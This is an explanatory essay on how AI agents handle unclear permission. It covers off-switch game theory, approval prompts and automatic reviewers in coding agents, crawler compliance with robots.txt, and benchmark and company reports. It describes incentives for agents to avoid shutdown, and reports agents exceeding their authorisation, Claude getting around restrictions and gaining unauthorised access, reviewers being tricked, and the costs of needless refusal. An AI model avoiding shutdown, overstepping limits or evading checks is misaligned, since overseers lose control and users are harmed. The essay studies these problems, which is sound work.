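A robot can take an action whose value to a person, *U*, is unknown to the robot. It can act immediately without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off. A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting prevents every harmful action and has no downside. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot believes that *U* could be either positive or negative.

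This is the decision model with *c* = 0 and *r* = 0. For the ink purchase, waiting beats the next best option by 10*p* or 90(1 − *p*), whichever is smaller. That is 5 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.9 at *p* = 0.99. The incentive to wait shrinks as the agent nears certainty, and at *p* = 0.99 an asking cost of 1 removes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

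σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the second term is larger, the robot does better if it doesn't wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

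In simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", making the robot more uncertain than necessary about what the person wants strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that the off switch is the game's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

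Later papers found more conditions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI system with private information may have an incentive to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. For instance, the ink agent might know that a supplier is about to run out, and expect a user who doesn't know this to cancel a good purchase. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. The 2024 paper also warns that changes in who knows what can affect these incentives in unexpected ways, so telling the person what the agent knows before asking may not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown.

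### Obedience and wrongly specified beliefs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked what a robot gives up if it always follows orders. In their model, a person who knows what they want gives a series of orders, from which the robot infers their preferences. Always obeying is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. If they sometimes give poor orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by following its estimate of their preferences, but only if it sometimes disobeys.

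The result depends on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations where each action had ten features that mattered to the person. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models left out some of the relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed.

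The ink agent could easily lack a relevant feature. Suppose it knows that the office cares about price and delivery time, but not that the manager has promised to buy from a local supplier. The manager's instruction to avoid the cheapest shop then looks like a mistake, and an agent that trusts its own model may overrule it. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model would have led it to follow the first order in each case. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now should err towards obedience.

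Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the reassuring results fail when the agent's beliefs contain a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's goals makes it value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The −50 loss happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, so the average is negative whatever the human does, because they can never gain more than 2.

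A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to follow it, because the faulty agent sees no reason to. If the agent must obey the instruction automatically, the human can order the safe action and shut down the faulty agent when it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the agent can avoid situations where shutdown is possible. A large reward for accepting shutdown makes the agent shut down even when it is working properly, but a reward that only matches what it would otherwise have earned leaves it willing to avoid shutdown for any small gain.

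Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module. The example doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that the off-switch theorem depends on the agent reasoning correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the agent's reasoning has gone wrong, which is when an off switch is most useful.

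An agent that uses the decision model has the same problem. If someone enters *H* = 1 for the purchase instead of 90, the agent will treat buying ink like reading a page and never ask. A separate program that blocks any payment lacking a recorded approval would still stop the purchase, as long as the agent can't change the program or pay by another route.

### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent with caution built into its reasoning. The agent considers many models of the world and updates its confidence in each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be human. It tends to do this when the mentor seems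 likely to achieve much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate, and always does when that estimate is zero for every plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that, for a very broad class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause one. The designers don't have to list these events in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. This model fits everything the agent has seen, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among the models it considers. Any plan that would cause the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero.

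For the ink purchase, the agent would use the lowest plausible value of *p* instead of the average. Suppose its best estimate of *p* is 0.99, but *p* would be 0.7 under an interpretation it can't dismiss. Acting is worth 9 at 0.99 and −20 at 0.7, while asking is worth 6 even at 0.7. The agent therefore asks, although it would act under the ordinary calculation.

The result assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and that the mentor's behaviour is among those it thinks possible. Preventing a catastrophe also requires a mentor who wouldn't cause it. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of a harm, not repeats of it. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. They also give no limit on how often the agent defers before the chance becomes small, which an office would want to know before installing one.

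### When refusing does harm

The decision model gives refusing a value of zero, which is reasonable before a task begins but often wrong halfway through. For example, an agent switching ink suppliers might cancel the old contract and then find an unclear rule about placing the new order. Stopping at that point would leave the office without ink.

Let *S* be the harm of stopping. Acting then beats refusing when *p* > (*H* − *S*)/(*B* + *H*). With *S* = 60 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If *S* is greater than *H*, acting does less harm than stopping even when the person would have said no. An agent that assumes refusing does no harm will make the wrong choice in many such cases.

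Asking also becomes more attractive, since the agent should now ask when *p* is between 0.014 and about 0.967. This assumes the answer arrives before much of the harm occurs. If it arrives later, the delay adds to *c*, and the agent may need a temporary measure, such as extending the old contract for a month, if it has the authority.

This is a strong argument against stopping wherever a doubt arises, but a weaker one against refusing to start. An agent can usually avoid the problem by checking its permissions before it cancels anything. It can also place the new order first and cancel the old contract once the order is confirmed. Developers should be wary of giving the agent full credit for avoiding *S*, because an agent that starts without checking creates the problem that later seems to justify continuing.

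As refusals add up, they also make an agent less useful. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version of their monitor that refused every change its policy couldn't approve. On a standard set of agent tasks, the agent completed 42.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 85.1% when the monitor could defer decisions to a reviewing model. The strict version provided no measurable extra protection against attacks. These results depend on having a reviewing model good enough to judge the deferred changes.

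People may respond to such an agent by replacing it or switching off its checks. Consider ten purchases, nine with *p* = 0.95 and one with *p* = 0.5. If the agent refuses them all, the total value is 0. If the user switches off the checks and the agent makes them all, the first nine are worth 45 together and the last is worth −40, for a total of 5. The user therefore gains on average by switching off the checks, even though the agent then makes a purchase it should never have made on its own. If the agent asks about all ten and the user answers correctly, the total is 80.5.

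So a default that is safe for each decision can be unsafe overall if it leads people to choose an agent with no checks. This argument relies on a prediction about user behavior that the benchmark didn't test, and a developer could use the argument to excuse removing almost any safeguard that annoys customers. It is much less persuasive for actions such as large payments, which are rare enough that an occasional refusal inconveniences the user only slightly. An operator can also keep the checks on those actions outside the user's control, so a user who is tired of being asked about ink can't switch off the limit on the company's account.

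## Asking a person and what it costs

A user who leaves an agent's checks on can still defeat them by approving every request without reading it. The likelihood of this depends partly on when the agent asks and how much each answer covers. Coding agents have the best-documented approval systems, because they run commands on developers' own computers and can badly damage them.

### How an approval request works

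Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The prompt shows a short description, the exact command and a list of possible answers. In Anthropic's example, the command runs a project's tests. The developer can approve it, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, approve it and let an automatic reviewer handle later actions, or refuse.

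According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that usually lets it change files only in the current project and keeps it off the network. Codex acts freely inside the sandbox and asks permission before going outside it.

A plain yes in Claude Code covers one action. "Don't ask again" lasts until the session ends for file edits, but for a command it saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in the same project. The prompt offers this option only when it can show everything the new rule would allow.

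Saved rules can conflict, and products resolve the conflicts differently. Suppose the ink agent's operator writes one rule to ask before every payment and another to allow payments to the usual shop. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an agent with the same order would ask. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that checks allow rules before it considers asking, so an agent with that order would pay without asking. Docker's order lets an operator make exceptions to a general rule to ask, while Claude Code's prevents a forgotten allow rule from overriding an ask rule.

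If nobody answers, the request may stay open. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers agents that run on the company's servers, says that a paused session waits indefinitely for the developer's software to send "allow" or "deny" for each pending action. The table shows how these products handle this and other failures, based on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, and the pages cited above and below.

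| What goes wrong | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a request | Anthropic's hosted agents | The session normally waits indefinitely |
| A scripted run has nobody to ask | Claude Code | Blocks the action unless a rule or program approves it |
| The automatic reviewer times out | Codex | Does not run the action |
| The automatic reviewer gives no verdict | Claude Code | Blocks the action |
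| The company's policy file is not valid JSON | Claude Code | Refuses to start |
| The company's policy can't be downloaded | Claude Code | Uses the last saved copy, or starts without that policy if there is none |
| A command rule doesn't state a decision | Codex | Treats the rule as a permission |

Most of these failures block the action. After a timeout, Codex also notifies the agent that the lack of an answer doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent may treat silence as a refusal and give up on a task that its user would have approved an hour later.

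The last two rows show failures in the other direction. Anthropic lets companies require a fresh copy of their policy before Claude Code starts, but a network fault can then stop every developer from working. When several command rules match, OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest, but it treats a rule with no decision field as "allow". A developer who meant to forbid a command but forgot that field would let Codex run it outside the sandbox without a prompt.

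Claude Code handles invalid settings more cautiously, much as the asymmetric rule handles malformed signals. An allow rule with an unusable file pattern approves nothing, but a deny rule with the same fault still protects the exact path it names. According to Anthropic, if Claude Code can't read the list of prohibitions in a company's policy, it also withholds the permissions written beside it. The ink shop's broken manifest, which lost its restrictions and left the agent free to pay, would have done less harm under this rule.

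Anthropic makes exceptions where the strict value could do damage. For example, companies use small programs called hooks to check an agent's actions. If the setting for turning off hooks is invalid, Claude Code ignores it, because enforcing it would turn off the company's own checks.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people notice the dangerous ones.

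The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

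Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those. They blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support a change it was making to its product. But the rate is low enough to matter even if real users are several times more careful. In the earlier model of the ink purchase, if the reviewer misses 86% of forbidden requests, asking is the best choice only when the chance of permission is between about 0.90 and 0.92, and if the reviewer misses 95%, asking is never the best choice.

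Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set a rule allowing every command that begins with "python". Because Python can run almost any program, this rule removes most of the protection. These figures support the earlier prediction that people who tire of checks will switch them off.

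Browser makers had the same trouble with security warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's. Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice more prominent. People still didn't understand it well, but nearly 30% more of them stayed away from the site. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment may therefore depend as much on the style of prompt as on human attention.

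### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces prompts by making many actions safe enough to run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone.

OpenAI instead sent those 720 to a second AI agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With the sandbox and the reviewer, Codex therefore asked the user about three of 10,000 actions. Most of the reduction came from the sandbox, which doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

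Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, reviews each action that the rules don't already settle, except file reads and most edits inside the project. As Anthropic first described it, a fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about whether to block it. The second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what its user authorised.

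| Test | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions | 0.4% | – |
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | – | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | – | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overeager actions | – | 9.7% |
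| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injections | – | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant of these to unclear permission, and also the least certain. It comes from about nine mistakes in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's figure for wrongful blocks has a different weakness, because OpenAI treated the user's approval as the right answer. If users approve dangerous commands by reflex, some of those blocks were correct.

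In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the printer supplies" as approval for a yearly contract.

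Anthropic tries to limit such errors by hiding the agent's own explanations from the classifier, which receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent could argue that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. OpenAI's reviewer does receive the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, though not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more context but also more text that could mislead it.

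besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich independently tested auto mode on ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of risky actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. These results are much worse than Anthropic's, which suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what they want.

Auto mode did better than manual approval in real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems flagged from May to June 2026, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

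Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when those models ran without extra checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Neither company treats its reviewer as fully reliable. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to trick their reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that an agent hiding its aims could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

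### What people want an agent to share

A reviewer of this kind judges whether an action is dangerous and authorised. Another approach is to predict how a particular person would answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked people what they would allow, then built a system to predict it (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026).

Researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided which personal data the assistant could pass to tools such as a travel booking service. Their options were to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

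These mistakes made people more cautious. In the ordinary scenarios, 17.2% of people never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% in the scenarios with mistakes, though people also had fewer chances to choose it there. The change in outright refusals is more convincing, because the percentage who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2% despite the fewer chances.

Participants still shared too much. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was needed, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't. They were more careful with sensitive data, but sometimes too careful, withholding Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required one. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data.

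Wu and colleagues predicted these answers by giving a language model a person's earlier decisions, along with recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. The system was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly predicted a yes for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. Out of 100 requests, it would then decide 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave 74 to the person.

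The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because people had said yes to 69% of the requests in the test. The system was right 66.9% of the time for people whose earlier decisions it hadn't seen, slightly worse than a program that always answered yes. With one to four of a person's past scenarios, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out the cases where people had asked to decide again next time and so most clearly wanted to keep control. Because the system learns from people's choices, it also learns their oversharing.

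### Who decides under each remedy

An agent can reduce fatigue by asking only about consequential acts, such as paying for the ink. OpenAI does something similar with Codex on its own network, allowing expected websites, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. The person then gets few enough questions to read each one properly, but whoever sets the rules decides what those questions are. Toolmakers have some influence too, because Codex always asks before using a tool that its maker has labelled destructive.

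Grouping requests gives the person one larger decision in place of many small ones. Claude Code can write a plan and ask for approval before it changes anything, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected many plans because they disliked the proposed code, not because they saw a risk, but they were evidently reading the plans. Approving a plan lets the user control the direction of the work, but the agent chooses what the plan mentions. One approval option also switches Claude Code to auto mode, where the classifier, not the user, judges any step the plan left out. For routine purchases, an agent could list a month's orders with their prices and let the user refuse any single item.

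With a standing permission, the agent acts on a decision the user made earlier. A user might allow it to buy black cartridges from one shop for up to $60 until the end of March. The expiry date limits the damage if she forgets the rule or her needs change. The agent then has to ask her again, though she gains little from this if she renews everything by reflex. An expiry date also doesn't help much if the permission is too broad, since an hour of permission to run any Python code can do more harm than a year of ink purchases. Codex offers a very narrow permission for actions its reviewer has refused. The user can approve the exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

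Letting a model answer moves control furthest from the user. Wu and colleagues' system bases its decisions on the user's past choices, but the developer sets how confident it must be before it acts without her. With an automatic reviewer, the developer or the user's employer also writes much of the policy. On Anthropic's hosted service, the operator's software can't override the automatic reviewer's denials. This protects people from their own approvals, which the tester study gives some reason to do, but it means the user no longer decides.

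A user can keep part of that control by writing fixed rules. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier treats "don't push" in a conversation as a prohibition. But Anthropic warns that compaction can erase the instruction, so it recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

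## How agents treat unclear and blocking signals in practice

A deny rule works because the agent's software enforces it, whatever the model outputs. Most permission signals aren't enforced this way, so their effect depends on the program that reads them. A crawler's developer decides in advance whether it will obey robots.txt. An agent's behavior depends on what its model outputs during each task, so the same agent may obey a limit on one run and ignore it on the next.

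### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 bots that visited 36 of their university's websites over 40 days. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, publishing four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual file, which disallowed only three minor paths. The second set a 30-second delay between requests for all bots. The third restricted all but eight bots to one section of the site, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for the same bots. The eight exempt bots included Google's and Bing's. Kim and colleagues checked every file with Google's parser, so formatting mistakes can't explain what the bots did.

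Each rule had its own measure of compliance. For the delay, it was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the partial ban, it was the share of requests that went to permitted pages or robots.txt. Under the total ban, bots could still read robots.txt, so the measure was the share of requests that went to that file.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section open | Whole site closed |
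|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| Crawlers for search marketing | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Browsers run without a window, often by scrapers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average, including other types | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter robots.txt rules. Part of the difference comes from how they measured compliance, however, since a slow bot can respect a crawl delay by accident. Many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before robots.txt asked them to.

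The figures for AI assistants match those for a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT needs them. It is one of the bots in the study most like an agent acting on a user's request. It requested only robots.txt under the total ban but mostly ignored the partial one. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, did much the same, with 30.5% compliance under the partial ban and 100% under the total one. The reason is unclear, but the bots may have been slow to detect the earlier partial ban, or they may have handled its exception differently from Google's parser.

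A company's promise to obey robots.txt was an imperfect guide to how its crawler behaved. Amazon's and Anthropic's crawlers complied fully with both bans, as promised. Apple had made the same promise, but only 4.3% of its crawler's requests complied with the total ban. Perplexity had made no promise, and its crawler complied with the partial ban 90% of the time and the total ban 20.2% of the time. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite covered only seven AI bots, and the six whose makers promised to respect robots.txt all did so.

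During each of the two bans, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt, so they didn't see the rules. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week, although Google's guideline is every 24 hours. If the ink shop closed its checkout on Monday, a bot that checks less than once a week could still be using the old rules the following Monday. A clearer file wouldn't help, because the signal is effectively missing when the developer doesn't make the bot check for it.

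The percentages are also an imperfect measure of obedience. Under the total ban, a bot that fetched ten forbidden pages would score 90% if it also fetched robots.txt 90 times, but 9% if it fetched the file once. A bot that read the file once and then stayed away might not be counted, because Kim and colleagues excluded bots with fewer than five visits under any version. Some offenders may also have been impostors, since any program can give another bot's name.

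### Agents whose limits are unstated

An agent's limits are rarely as explicit as "Disallow: /" in a robots.txt file. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, and developed them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would exceed the instructions. The test environment didn't block those actions, but every task could be completed without them. The agent could also question a simulated user, who refused any proposal that exceeded the original request.

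Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posted a reply from the user's account that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. The user hadn't forbidden posting, but a request to consult a forum doesn't authorise the agent to post there.

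The table shows how the rate of unauthorised action varied. The middle two comparisons use matched pairs of tasks.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action directly harmful or not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious instruction | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

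Ordinary pressures from sources such as the user's own settings, files in the workspace or messages from other people made agents go wrong more often than text written to manipulate them did. Developers who test only for attacks would therefore miss much of the problem. The differences between harmful and harmless actions, and between low and high reasoning effort, could easily be due to chance.

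More capable models weren't reliably better at staying within their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of their tasks, but their rates of unauthorised action ranged from 10.5% for GPT in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM in its worst. Across all 24 configurations, the completion rate was unrelated to the rate of unauthorised action. The harness also made a difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

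Agents that first asked the user overstepped less often, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the researchers didn't randomly assign agents to ask or stay silent. The agents that asked may have overstepped less because they were more careful in other ways, or because the limits in their tasks were easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures, and everyday errands may contain fewer traps. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they could have missed others.

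*SudoBench* (2026) tests what happens when an agent lacks information about who has authority. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a memo and complete its action items. The memo comes from an authenticated author in one version and an unauthenticated party in the other. If the agent's software passes the authentication status to the model, a correct model acts on the first memo and refuses the second. If it doesn't, the model receives the same text in both cases.

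A model cannot solve the second problem by reading more carefully. If it acts on the memo with probability *q*, its chance of handling both versions correctly in separate runs is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. *SudoBench* reports that models without the information they need carry out unauthorised requests. Its audit of four agent systems related to OpenClaw found that none gave the model this information. Developers could fix this by passing the model a signal that already exists.

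### Refusing or asking without need

Tests that count only unauthorised actions reward an agent that does nothing. SudoBench's paired design avoids this because a model that refuses every memo gets the authorised version wrong.

The tasks by Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on how often agents refused outright. Agents finished 92.2% of runs, and in about another 6% they neither finished nor did anything unauthorised. Every task had a permitted solution, so needless refusals ended at most about 6% of runs. The true figure is probably lower, because some agents ran out of time or steps. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs. In one, it was supposed to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched elsewhere, read a private finance file and was still looking when it reached the limit.

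In these tests, agents overstepped at least three times as often as they refused unnecessarily. The ratio could be very different elsewhere, since Zhang and colleagues chose tasks likely to make agents overstep. It also doesn't cover separate programs that check an agent's actions, which can be far too strict. Hempel and colleagues built a strict monitor that halved the number of harmless tasks an agent completed.

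Needless questions are harder to count. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Every task could be finished without further permission, so some of these questions were probably unnecessary. But a question can be reasonable even if the answer doesn't end up mattering, and Zhang and colleagues didn't judge whether each one was. Their simulated user also didn't model fatigue from answering questions.

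*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a standard that could help with this. It starts from the claims an action depends on, such as the claim that the user means this flight reservation and not another. The agent may act if each claim meets one of these conditions:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the question, and the user decided it or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
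- **Disclosed:** the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Suppose a user says "cancel my flight". If a complete search finds one reservation, the agent can cancel it without asking a question. If the search finds two, the agent can ask which one the user means, or it can cancel one and mention the other, provided the user can still reverse the cancellation.

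An agent that acts and then discloses its doubt avoids interrupting the user, but the user has to read the message in time to reverse the action. For the ink order, if the shop allows free cancellation for a day, an agent could buy the cartridge that is more likely to be right and report its doubt at once. That would be a poor choice on a Friday evening if nobody reads messages until Monday, because the free cancellation period would already have ended.

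### Anthropic's review of Claude's conduct

Those experiments used simulated tasks, but Anthropic has also found Claude overstepping on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's tests and its own use of the model. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic groups the cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, got around limits in its own web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

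Anthropic's review doesn't say how often Claude worked around restrictions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts examined and the share of runs affected. Most of the cases came from a transcript search that Anthropic began in July 2026, looking first for severe security incidents and later for milder ones. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but calculating a rate would also require counting the times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

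*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). This figure is weak evidence of what the model does when something blocks it, because most responses probably involve no restriction at all. If one response in 1,000 met a restriction, a rate of 0.01% would mean that the model circumvented one in ten of the restrictions it met.

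The same summary suggests some progress between models. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from a harder version of the test, in which the testers wrote the start of the model's response.

Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. Because the test asked for an attack, it is a poor guide to how often an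 agent would overstep in everyday tasks, but it does show that a model can act outside its intended scope.

Anthropic explained the cases in its October review by saying that its alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use (Sizov, 2026, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*). Claude may therefore have learned to respect limits in conversation without respecting them as reliably when it operates a browser.

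Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case in the review. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and new ones may look different. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar control for test environments. A classifier watches for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. None of these measures relies on the model to interpret a restriction correctly or comply with it.

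### Misreading and disregard

An agent that goes past a restriction may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and given it too little weight. A better file format can help only in the first case. One way to tell the two apart is to make the signal clearer and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to this error rather than to a decision by a model to break out. On that account, the models misread their situation because people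 had given them false information.

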